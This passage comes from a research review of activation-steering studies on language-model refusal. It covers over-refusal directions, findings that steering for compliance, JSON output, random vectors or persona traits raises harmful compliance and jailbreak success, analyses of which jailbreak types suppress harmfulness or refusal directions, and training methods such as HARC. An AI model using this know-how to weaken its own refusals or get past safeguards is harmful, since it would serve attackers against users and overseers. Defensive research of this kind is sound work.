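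The size of the core is less certain than its existence. An earlier version of the paper used the same cut-off of 1,000 and reported only 421 to 591 shared features. Because few features are active at a time, those near the bottom of such a long list may barely distinguish the two groups. Using the same benign prompts for every category probably also inflates the overlap, since a feature unusually rare on those prompts will rank highly in almost every category.

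The features are also hard to name. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label them from the prompts on which they were most active. GPT-4 labeled one feature "Missing-input/external-content requests" based on the combined data and "Malware and doxxing requests" based on prompts about crime. Either the feature responds to both kinds of request, or the label mostly describes the prompts GPT-4 was given.

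Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used more closely matched prompts to look for a core shared by refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals due to safety. For example, a model can't give a fictional person's phone number and shouldn't give a private individual's. They paired each prompt with an almost identical control about a target for which the model could answer safely and accurately.

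Across 213 sets of prompts and six models, the two refusal directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Son and colleagues also report that a common direction makes up 0.92 to 0.95 of each one's length, but this follows from the cosine, so it isn't separate evidence. Two unit vectors with a cosine of c each have a component of √((1 + c)/2) along the direction midway between them, which is 0.71 even when the vectors are perpendicular.

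The overlap was also asymmetric. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues propose that refusal is determined first and the reason for it in later layers. This fits the finding that directions with similar effects on refusal can produce different explanations.

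### The direction of over-refusal

If refusals of harmful and benign requests share a common component, steering the model away from refusal should reduce both. To reduce only over-refusal, a developer would need a direction specific to it. The obvious candidate is the mean activation on benign prompts that the model refuses, minus the mean on benign prompts that it answers.

Joad and colleagues computed this direction in Gemma and found that it depended heavily on the source of the prompts. Directions from separate samples of one large collection had an average cosine of 0.77 with each other, but only about 0.15 with a direction based on refused benign prompts from XSTest. The ordinary harmful-minus-benign direction was closer to the XSTest direction, with a cosine of 0.53. The XSTest direction used only 23 refused prompts, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

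Estimates of the cosine between the over-refusal and ordinary refusal directions vary just as widely. Joad and colleagues found about 0.12 in Gemma-2-9B, whereas Maskey and colleagues found 0.90 in Gemma-3-4B. The two studies used different models and different prompts, and averaging over different mixes of tasks can give different directions.

### One global vector or one for each task

Maskey and colleagues tested whether vectors for individual tasks would reduce over-refusal more precisely. In Llama-3.1-8B, they compared ablating the global harmful-refusal direction with a method that steers differently for each task:

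| Intervention | Over-refusal | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 65% |
| Global ablation | 25% | 20% |
| Task-specific steering | 0% | 30% |

Global ablation reduced over-refusal by 30 percentage points, but it also reduced warranted refusal by 45 points. Task-specific steering did better on both measures, reducing over-refusal by 55 points and warranted refusal by 35. But the model still lost more than half of its warranted refusals, which would be unacceptable in most deployed systems. These results come from single runs on a small dataset.

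The comparison doesn't show that the task-specific vectors caused the improvement. Ablating the global vector mostly removes refusal of harmful requests, as expected, because the vector comes from such requests. A fairer test would include one general over-refusal vector, applied at the same layers as the task-specific ones. Layer choice matters, since steering at layer 30 alone cut over-refusal from 55% to about 18%. The benefit of task-specific vectors may also be smaller in Qwen and Gemma, where over-refusal directions varied less between tasks.

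Audio models show a similar trade-off. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), steering somewhat reduced refusals of harmless spoken requests that sounded dangerous, but it could also reduce refusals of dangerous ones.

### Safety that fails under pressure

Other methods appear to avoid this trade-off, at least on ordinary harmful requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to answer more benign prompts that sound harmful. They then checked whether steering reduced the models' general ability, their safety on plain harmful requests, or their safety on requests that followed a jailbreak prefix, which is text designed to get around a model's safeguards.

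Goyal and Daumé compared five methods. Four add a vector to the activations, and the simplest of these uses a difference of means. To protect warranted refusal, they included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of good behaviour that define the vector. The table shows results for the difference of means, before and after steering. The safety scores come from Llama Guard 2, and 1 is the safest.

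| Model | Benign prompts answered | Safety on plain requests | Safety with a jailbreak prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Steering looks fairly safe only when judged on plain requests, where over-refusal fell in every model and safety changed by at most 0.08. With a jailbreak prefix, safety fell by 0.15 to 0.28. Across all five methods, the drop ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, and the method with the smallest drop also cut Qwen's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 62% to 33%.

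The fifth method, partial orthogonalization, is the most direct attempt to separate over-refusal from warranted refusal. It computes a false-refusal vector f from benign prompts that sound harmful and a true-refusal vector t from harmful ones, in both cases by subtracting the mean for ordinary harmless prompts. It then removes some or all of the overlap. With t scaled to length one, the result is

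w = f − λ(f·t)t

If t = (1, 0), f = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 1, then w = (0, 0.8), which is perpendicular to t. Ablating w therefore leaves an activation's component along t unchanged.

Partial orthogonalization barely changed safety on plain requests, with differences between −0.03 and +0.05. Under jailbreak prefixes, safety fell by 0.09 to 0.25, which was still a smaller drop than with the difference of means. Protecting one direction of true refusal was therefore not enough to protect refusal in general.

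Goyal and Daumé explain their results by proposing that a jailbreak prefix moves the activations for a harmful request towards those for harmless ones. They saw this shift in the first two principal components at layer 20, which is suggestive, but those components leave out most of the activation. A simple example shows how such a shift could produce their results. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's projection onto some direction exceeds 5. A plain harmful request scores 10, a harmful request with a jailbreak prefix scores 6, and an over-refused benign prompt scores 5.5. Steering that subtracts 2 from all three lowers the benign prompt to 3.5, so the model answers it, and leaves the plain harmful request refused at 8. But it also lowers the request with the jailbreak prefix to 4, so the model answers that too.

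The same thing could happen with any method that makes a model less likely to refuse, including retraining or a more permissive system prompt. Goyal and Daumé compared steered models only with unsteered ones, so their results don't show that steering is worse than these alternatives. They did find a similar weakness in a different use of steering. Models steered to rely more on the text supplied with a question were also more easily misled by irrelevant text.

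Developers could include jailbreak prompts when they choose the steering vector or its strength. Goyal and Daumé chose theirs using only plain harmful requests and benign ones that sounded harmful, so their selection did not favour resistance to jailbreaks. They doubt that tuning on known attacks would protect a model against new ones.

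## Steering for harmless ends can raise harmful compliance

Goyal and Daumé steered models to refuse less often, so some loss of safety was foreseeable. A loss is more surprising when the purpose of the steering has nothing to do with refusal. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used vectors computed from benign data to steer three chat models towards goals a developer might reasonably have, and the models then answered harmful requests more often. The researchers assumed that the developer controls the steering and that attackers can only send prompts.

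### Compliance and JSON

Xiong and colleagues designed one vector to reduce refusals of harmless requests. They paired each of 100 Alpaca instructions with the start of a refusal and with the start of a helpful answer, and used the first principal component of the activations as the direction between refusing and complying. The other vector makes a model answer in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. It is the difference between the model's mean activations on requests with an instruction to use JSON and on the same requests without it.

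Both vectors did their jobs. Each figure below comes from 100 prompts, before and after steering:

| Model | Harmless requests refused (compliance vector) | Valid JSON (JSON vector) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9% → 6% | 61% → 74% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% → 0% | 63% → 69% |
| Gemma-7B | 18% → 1% | 69% → 81% |

The researchers then gave the models 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. Both vectors raised harmful compliance in every model. The compliance vector raised it from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3-8B, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2-7B. Llama-3-8B had refused only two of the 100 harmless requests before steering, so its developer would have gained almost nothing from steering it.

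The compliance result may overstate the risk for a careful developer. Xiong and colleagues chose the vector's strength by looking for good responses to benign questions and a low refusal rate on 100 SorryBench questions, which they describe as harmful. This favours a strength at which the model answers harmful questions. The JSON vector doesn't have this problem, because its strength comes from the benign prompts. Steering with it moves each activation's component along the JSON direction to the average for prompts that ask for JSON, much as affine editing does for refusal.

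The size of the effect also depends on who is judging. Xiong and colleagues scored refusals of harmful SorryBench prompts with a small classifier and with a fine-tuned language model. Each cell gives the refusal rate without steering, with the compliance vector and with the JSON vector:

| Model | Small classifier | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85%, 79%, 75% | 90%, 83%, 86% |
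| Llama-3-8B | 25%, 11%, 23% | 86%, 30%, 83% |
| Gemma-7B | 85%, 53%, 70% | 90%, 68%, 85% |

The judges' scores for unsteered Llama-3-8B differ by 61 points. Their scores all show that both vectors reduce refusal in all three models, but the second judge's scores show a drop of only 3 to 5 points from the JSON vector. The evidence that formatting alone damages safety is therefore fairly consistent, but the damage may be small.

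Steering also made the models easier to jailbreak. Without steering, one automated attack succeeded on 77% of HarmBench requests against Llama-2-7B. The success rate rose to 95% with the compliance vector and about 89% with the JSON vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often, but Xiong and colleagues tried them on only 50 requests, and steering added between two and seven successes.

### The first words of a reply

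Xiong and colleagues think that steering does its damage in the first few words. Because each token depends on those before it, the probability of a whole reply splits into two factors:

P(reply | request) = P(first k tokens | request) × P(remaining tokens | request, first k tokens)

Suppose a model opens its replies to harmful requests with a refusal 90% of the time. It never gives harmful content after a refusal opening, but does so 80% of the time after any other opening. Its rate of harmful compliance is then 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. If steering lowers the share of refusal openings to 50%, the rate rises to 40%, even though the model continues each opening as before. A vector that steers the model toward JSON could have this effect by making an opening bracket more likely than "I'm sorry".

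To test this idea, Xiong and colleagues took 125 harmful replies written by another model and compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models at each position. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and less after that. This fits the explanation, but any strong intervention might also have its largest effect at the start, where the next token is least constrained. Steering only the first few tokens, or all tokens except those, would be a more direct test.

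They also argue that steering makes the model's activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. They plotted activations at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while keeping near neighbours close together, and drew a straight line to separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The compliance vector moved 60.8% of harmful prompts to the harmless side, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%.

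These percentages are weak evidence. t-SNE distorts distances and directions, and Xiong and colleagues call the plot qualitative. The plot also compares steered harmful prompts with unsteered harmless ones. Steering moves harmless prompts too, so a harmful prompt can cross a fixed line while the steered model still separates the two groups. The crossing rates also don't match the model's behaviour, because they are nearly equal for the two vectors, while the compliance vector cut Llama-3-8B's refusals by 56 points and the JSON vector cut them by 3, as scored by the fine-tuned judge.

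### Adding refusals to the data

As a repair, Xiong and colleagues rebuilt the compliance vector from 50 benign instructions paired with helpful answers and 50 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They tested it on Llama-3-8B:

| Steering | Harmless requests refused | Harmful compliance, plain requests | Harmful compliance, automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 73% |
| Compliance vector | 0% | 36% | 93% |
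| Repaired vector | 1% | 5% | 76% |

On plain requests, the repair removed all but 1 point of the increase in harmful compliance. Under attack, harmful compliance stayed 3 points above the unsteered rate, and the attack still succeeded about three times in four.

This test makes it hard to tell whether the repaired vector does anything useful. All its results are within 3 points of the unsteered model's, and its benefit over no steering is one harmless request in 100. If the benign examples push the vector towards compliance and the harmful ones push it back, they could largely cancel out, leaving a vector that is safe because it has little effect. A model that refuses many harmless requests, such as Gemma-7B, would be a better test. With a similar safeguard, Goyal and Daumé's models did become more helpful, but they lost more of their resistance to jailbreaks.

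### Random vectors and benign features

Steering towards compliance or JSON changes how a reply begins, but even random vectors, chosen for no purpose, can raise harmful compliance. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) added 1,000 random vectors, one at a time, to the middle layer of several chat models and tested each on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Without steering, the models answered none of the requests. With a random vector, Llama-3.1-8B answered 4.6% on average and Qwen2.5-7B answered 3.8%.

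Steering did not simply break the models. The language model that judged the responses counted incoherent ones as safe, and people who checked 100 of the responses it called harmful agreed with it on 94. At the strength used for Llama, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point. The vectors were large, though. For Llama, each was three quarters as long as a typical activation at the steered layer.

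Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder. Harmful compliance again averaged 4.6%, although a developer might expect these features to be more predictable than random vectors because they have labels. Some of the most harmful features had innocuous labels, such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options". In tests on a single prompt, features produced harmful compliance rates 1 to 4 points higher than random vectors at the same layer and strength, but the larger test gives little sign of a difference.

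Of the 1,000 features, 817 made Llama answer at least one harmful request. This share is far above the average success rate of 4.6% because each feature was tested on 100 requests. If every feature had an independent 4.6% chance of success on each request, about 99% of features would succeed at least once.

The paper's text gives 353 as the number of features that affected at least five requests, but a caption gives 668. The lower figure is more plausible. If all features had equal and independent chances of success, about 490 would reach five. But 183 features had no successes and the most harmful one had 35, and this concentration should lower the number that reach five. Among the random vectors, which had the same average, 387 reached five.

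The concentration also shows that some features are much more dangerous than others, beyond what chance would produce. But Korznikov and colleagues found that a feature that raised compliance in one category of harm was often little more likely than average to raise it in another, so testing features on a few harmful requests would miss many dangerous ones. This weak transfer between categories may be limited to vectors unrelated to harm. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) computed a vector from a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, and it raised harmful compliance in all 16 categories they tested.

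When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama with the "brand identity" feature and asked for a scam email, the model began with a refusal and then wrote the email. Steering can evidently weaken refusal after the opening words as well, so those words don't seem to fully determine whether the model complies.

### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain the damage?

Steering vectors that raise harmful compliance may do so because they happen to point away from the refusal direction. Any vector that reduces the component along that direction should make a model more compliant, whatever the vector's label.

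Korznikov and colleagues compared the refusal direction with the 30 features that had affected the most requests. The average cosine similarity was 0.027, hardly more than random vectors would give. Several of the features pointed slightly towards refusal, including the most harmful one, which had a cosine of 0.005. Of the seven features listed individually, the one most opposed to refusal had a cosine of −0.022. At the strength used, steering with it would move an activation along the refusal direction by less than 2% of the activation's length.

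*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reaches a different conclusion using different vectors. The researchers built vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. For each trait, they subtracted the model's mean activation on multiple-choice answers without the trait from its mean on answers with it. They tested six models on JailbreakBench, with plain requests and with simple jailbreak text. Steering raised harmful compliance by as much as 57 points and lowered it by as much as 50 points.

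In each of five models, a trait vector's cosine to the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in how strongly the vector changed harmful compliance. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made the model more compliant, and vectors that pointed towards it made the model safer. As expected, the overlap also affected how the Qwen models responded to benign requests. A vector against LGBTQ rights, which pointed towards refusal, sharply increased over-refusal, while the self-awareness vector reduced it.

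This is a strong correlation, but it comes from few vectors. The statistics reported for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, which showed no relationship, imply only about nine. The researchers also present the results for the kind of jailbreak text that gave the clearest effect. They found that overlap mattered more in larger models, but this is hard to interpret because steering vectors may simply be longer in those models, and cosine similarity ignores length.

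The more important test removed the refusal component from each steering vector before adding it. If that component caused the increase in harmful compliance, the increase should have disappeared. It shrank by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest.

The cosine can predict nearly all of the variation even though removing the overlap changes little. Suppose refusal depends equally on five perpendicular directions, and a vector that opposes one of them usually opposes the other four by the same amount. The cosine with any one of the five would then predict the effect almost perfectly, but removing that one would reduce the effect by only a fifth. The researchers similarly suggest that the refusal direction is one part of a larger safety subspace. They also suggest that later layers may recreate the component after it is removed.

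Both studies can therefore be right. Trait vectors overlap with the refusal direction by varying amounts, and the overlap predicts their effect well. Random vectors and sparse autoencoder features barely overlap with it, so something else must make some of them dangerous. Their average effect is also much smaller than the largest effects of trait vectors. The evidence does rule out the stronger claim that a vector is safe if it is perpendicular to the refusal direction. Even trait vectors kept most of their effect after their overlap with it was removed.

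A perpendicular vector might also weaken refusal by making the activation longer. Llama models rescale each activation to a standard length before every attention step and MLP. If an activation has length 100 and steering adds a perpendicular vector of length 75, the result has length 125. Rescaling then shrinks all the original components by a fifth, including the one along the refusal direction. This could make any large vector slightly harmful, though it wouldn't explain why one feature affects 35 requests and another affects none. Steering may also push activations outside the range that later layers normally handle.

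Neither study tested the other's kind of vector. Korznikov and colleagues measured the cosine only for the most harmful features, so they could not tell whether it distinguishes them from harmless ones. The most useful next experiment would add trait vectors, features and random vectors to the same model, at the same layer and scaled to the same length, and measure how much of the damage the cosine explains.

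### Learning which direction to remove

There may be a better direction to remove than the standard refusal direction. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used optimisation to find a direction for each steering vector that, when removed from the vector, would restore refusal of harmful requests. Two constraints limited how much the vector's intended effect could change and how much over-refusal could increase.

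They tested vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives harmful compliance averaged over the three traits and over seven conditions, namely plain requests and six kinds of attack:

| Steering vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
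| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction reduced harmful compliance to about the unsteered level or lower, including under three attacks not used in the optimisation. The vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect on average, depending on the model. Over-refusal on XSTest's borderline prompts rose by at most about 4 points compared with the original steering.

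Li and Kasneci conclude that the damage comes from a part of the vector that is largely separable from the useful part, but the results support a more modest claim. Removing a purely harmful part should return a model to its unsteered level, but both Qwen models became safer than that. This is possible because subtracting a vector's component along a learned direction can introduce a component the vector didn't have. For example, a steering vector could be (1, 0), where the first coordinate is the intended trait and a negative second coordinate means a push towards refusal. Removing its component along (0.28, 0.96) and restoring its original length gives (0.96, −0.28), which keeps 96% of the intended component and adds a push towards refusal.

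So the method may partly work by adding refusal. That would still be useful to a developer, and the constraint on over-refusal limits how much refusal it adds. When Li and Kasneci dropped that constraint for Llama's corrigibility vector, over-refusal rose by 13 points instead of falling by 2. When they dropped both constraints, it rose by 50 points.

Cosine similarities between the learned directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, so they overlap but are not interchangeable. Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5-7B and removed the average from a new steering vector for sycophancy. The original vector had raised harmful compliance by 10.6 points, and removing the average direction reduced the increase to 4.7 points. Removing a direction learned specifically for sycophancy brought harmful compliance 5.5 points below the unsteered level. A developer would therefore get the best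 results by learning a direction for each new vector, which takes 90 minutes to two hours on one high-end GPU.

Their data also offer some support for a second kind of damage. If overlap with a refusal direction explained all the damage, reversing a steering vector should reverse its effect on safety. This roughly held in Qwen2.5-7B, where, under one attack, adding the vectors raised harmful compliance by 16.2 points and subtracting them lowered it by 11.5. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which Korznikov and colleagues tested their features, adding the vectors raised harmful compliance by 14.3 points and subtracting them also raised it, by 12.7. But these are averages over three traits, and Llama's unsteered rate was too low to fall much. The same pattern could appear if one trait's vector raised compliance only when added and another's only when subtracted.

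### Changes in other behaviours

Steering may accidentally change other behaviours besides harmful compliance. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark called SteeringControl in an earlier version, measures how steering a model towards one goal affects its other behaviours. The study applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, aiming to increase harmful compliance, reduce hallucination or reduce bias. The 17 datasets also cover reasoning, honesty, moral judgement, political views and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

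They summarise the side effects in a number they call entanglement. It is the square root of the average squared change in score over all datasets outside the target:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

If four scores change by 0, 0, +6 and −8 points, the entanglement is √(100/4), or 5. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also makes an improvement count as much as a deterioration of the same size.

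Social behaviours and moral and political judgements changed most, whichever goal the researchers chose. Reasoning changed least, with entanglement below 2% throughout. Researchers usually check a steering vector by confirming that scores on knowledge and reasoning tests hold up. This check can miss the larger changes, because it tests the abilities that steering is least likely to disturb.

The direction of a side effect was often unpredictable. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In one setting, steering Llama to stay faithful to the text in its prompt also made it more biased and partly undid its refusal of harmful requests. Steering models to answer harmful requests did not always make them more toxic or less moral. It severely worsened Llama's scores for explicit bias and moral judgement but barely affected Qwen's.

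Siu and colleagues reduced the side effects by rejecting any vector that changed responses to ordinary Alpaca prompts too much. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which applies the vector only when a prompt resembles those it is meant for. For harmful compliance, it was as effective as unrestricted steering and had fewer side effects. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias prompts were too similar to the ordinary prompts used to set the condition, so the vector was active too often. Llama's partial loss of refusal also occurred under conditional steering, so restricting when a vector applies doesn't guarantee that it will preserve refusal.

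## Recognising harm, deciding to refuse, and the effect of reasoning and persona

A difference of means between harmful and benign prompts can mix harmfulness with refusal, because chat models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is 1 when the request is harmful and another is 1 when the model is about to refuse, and both are otherwise 0. Refused harmful requests are at (1, 1) and answered benign ones are at (0, 0). The difference of means is (1, 1), which doesn't show which coordinate controls the model's behaviour. The model's mistakes help separate the two coordinates, since harmful requests that it answers are at (1, 0) and benign requests that it refuses are at (0, 1).

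### Two tokens, two directions

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used such mistakes to study Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. It compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with the chat template's closing tokens. Models refused far fewer harmful requests without the closing tokens, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

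At each position, they found the centre of the refused harmful requests and the centre of the answered harmless ones, then checked which centre the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful centre, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless centre. After the template, the answered harmful requests were closer to the harmless centre, and the refused harmless requests were closer to the harmful one.

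A representation of refusal would produce the pattern after the template. But as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges, the pattern could also appear if the model had misjudged how harmful those requests were. The pattern at the end of the request could instead come from punctuation, because the last token there varies between prompts. If collections differ in their final punctuation, as AdvBench and Alpaca do, prompts from the same collection could cluster together whether or not the model refuses them.

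Zhao and colleagues took a difference of means at each position, calling the one from the first position the harmfulness direction and the one from the second the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, which puts them about 84° apart. This doesn't establish that they represent different concepts, since Llorente-Saguer's two ways of measuring harm also gave directions about 73° apart. Ordinary steering didn't distinguish Zhao and colleagues' directions, because adding either one made models refuse harmless requests.

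### A question about the request

Their next test asked the model about a request instead of asking it to carry the request out. The prompt describes what a user wants, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for an agreeable word, and a harmless one for a word typical of refusals. Zhao and colleagues give these examples in their slides:

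| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

The harmfulness direction changes the answers as a change in apparent harm would. It can't simply promote the word "Certainly", because adding it to an ordinary request produces a refusal. The refusal direction's result for the cake is weak evidence, since a vector with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". The result for the bomb is stronger evidence, because adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No", which in this task means that the request is harmless. A direction that made requests look more dangerous should have left the answer at "Certainly".

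On the forum page for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a commenter objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining, because a model that truly refused would not answer the question at all. The commenter said the experiment might therefore show that the refusal direction fails to cause refusal. An author confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test was the share of "No" answers, and explained that the team had made the model choose between two words so that the harmfulness and refusal directions would give opposite results. The author described "refusal direction" as a functional name for a vector that makes the model produce refusal words, which vary with context. The author added that without the forced choice, a steered model might sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer something like "No".

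The commenter is right about the label, but the main result still holds because the two directions have different effects on the model's answer about harm. The reply suggests that the refusal direction is shallower than its name implies. Gemma 7B's claim that gamification is harmful seems to be evidence against this, though a model that has started to refuse may simply generate a reason to continue the refusal.

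Zhao and colleagues also used the clusters at the end of the request to detect harmful requests. On harmful requests reworded to persuade Qwen2, the detector was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It also did well on harmless requests that the models had refused, so it was not simply flagging everything. Its signal changed little after fine-tuning that made a model accept harmful requests. Information about harm can therefore remain in the activations when a model no longer acts on it.

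Joad and colleagues found that a refusal direction can also affect the reason a model gives for refusing. Son and colleagues saw the same effect when they added their directions for missing knowledge and for safety to prompts that models normally answer. Refusals generally increased, most in Llama and least in Gemma.

### The argument about manner of speech

A forum post argues that the refusal direction tracks manner of speech more than danger. Its author took 15 pairs of short phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", and used the first principal component of the differences between their activations as a refusal direction. The author then wrote 20 sets of four sentences. Each set contains a harmful command, a neutral command, a harmful statement and a neutral statement. In one set, the commands ask for a tutorial on making a bomb or a candle, and the statements describe bombs or candles.

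In nine models, whether a text was a command or a statement affected its position along this direction much more than whether its content was harmful or neutral. The average effect sizes were 0.64 and 0.08, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This is good evidence about the author's direction, but Arditi and colleagues used a different one. The author derived theirs from a small set of stock phrases instead of requests, and didn't select it for its effect on refusal or test it by steering. Arditi and colleagues compared AdvBench with Alpaca, which both consist largely of commands, so subtracting one mean from the other should remove most of what commands have in common. Their vector also made models refuse ordinary Alpaca commands, which is hard to explain if it mainly represented "this is a command".

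Anticipating the objection that a better direction might exist, the author built one from the differences between harmful and neutral commands. It also mostly separated commands from statements. The method may explain this, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first. Suppose the first coordinate represents harm, and two harmful-minus-neutral differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3), so the first principal component has a harm coordinate of zero, even though the average points exactly along the harm axis.

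Neutral content scored higher than harmful content in 77% of comparisons, which the post also calls an inversion. But the author associates high scores with text that leads to compliance, so neutral text about a candle, for example, should score higher than harmful text about a bomb.

The general worry about phrasing is still justified. Wang and colleagues showed that activation classifiers rely heavily on format, and larger models didn't solve the problem. A classifier trained on harmful questions from BeaverTails caught 42% of AdvBench prompts using Llama-3.1-8B's activations, but only 17% using those of the 70-billion-parameter version. Phrasing can clearly dominate a detector, but there is much less evidence that it dominates the direction that controls refusal.

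### Training harm and refusal to act together

If a model can represent harm without refusing, training might couple the two more closely. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling). They extracted the harmfulness and refusal directions at the same positions as Zhao and colleagues, using 300 AdvBench prompts and 300 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers, so how separate they look depends on the layer.

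At layer 27, successful jailbreaks differed in which directions they suppressed. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction active. Requests disguised as code suppressed both. Reworded requests suppressed only the harmfulness direction, and the model complied even though the refusal direction was still active. This conflicts with the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, and suggests that activity along that direction isn't enough to make a model refuse.

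Chua and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from the first 32 tokens of replies. Even when the request hadn't activated the harmfulness direction, the model's activations often showed signs of harm once it was writing a harmful reply. The plotted signals may look stronger than they typically are, because they were measured for each type of attack at the token where the signal peaked.

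This map of attacks comes mainly from one Llama model and one Qwen model, and another model might have different weaknesses even if it were trained on the same data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave many one-billion-parameter models the same safety training and measured how often each model failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt. These rates correlated at 0.98 between models from the same pretraining run, but at only 0.81 between models from separate runs on the same data.

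HARC fine-tunes the model so that harmful prompts activate both directions. For a harmful prompt, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

p_harm is the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, p_ref is the cosine similarity between the activation after the template and the refusal direction, and m is the target for both on harmful requests. If m = 0.5, p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1, p_harm adds nothing to the loss because it exceeds the target, while p_ref adds 0.4, so raising p_ref reduces the loss. For a harmless prompt, any positive cosine similarity adds to the loss. Similar terms apply to replies. Another term trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and a final one discourages changes to its word probabilities on benign requests.

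The table compares HARC with the original models and with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The first column of results is an average over four kinds of jailbreak, and the other two give refusal rates on over-refusal benchmarks.

| Model | Successful attacks | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
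| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

HARC made both models much harder to jailbreak without a general rise in over-refusal, and it barely changed their average scores on tests of general ability. This is a better trade-off than Joad and colleagues got by adding a fixed vector.

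It is less clear that joining the two directions caused the improvement. Chua and colleagues say that comparing their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data isolates the effect of their coupling terms. But ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that protects responses to benign prompts, which could explain much of the difference in over-refusal. The coupling terms also link the directions only loosely, since they reward high values of p_harm and p_ref on the same prompts without making either depend on the other.

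HARC helped least with requests disguised as code. The success rate of these requests fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from about 42% to 34% in Qwen. A likely reason is that the training prompts looked little like code. Chua and colleagues instead argue that these activations are nearly perpendicular to both directions, which leaves training with almost no gradient to follow, but the gradient of a cosine is largest at a right angle. HARC also offers limited protection against someone who can retrain the model, since fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid it.

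### Why written reasoning weakens steering

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it replies. This can be hundreds of tokens long, and the model attends to it while writing the reply. If the chain of thought already contains an argument for refusing, steering the activations during the reply does not remove that argument.

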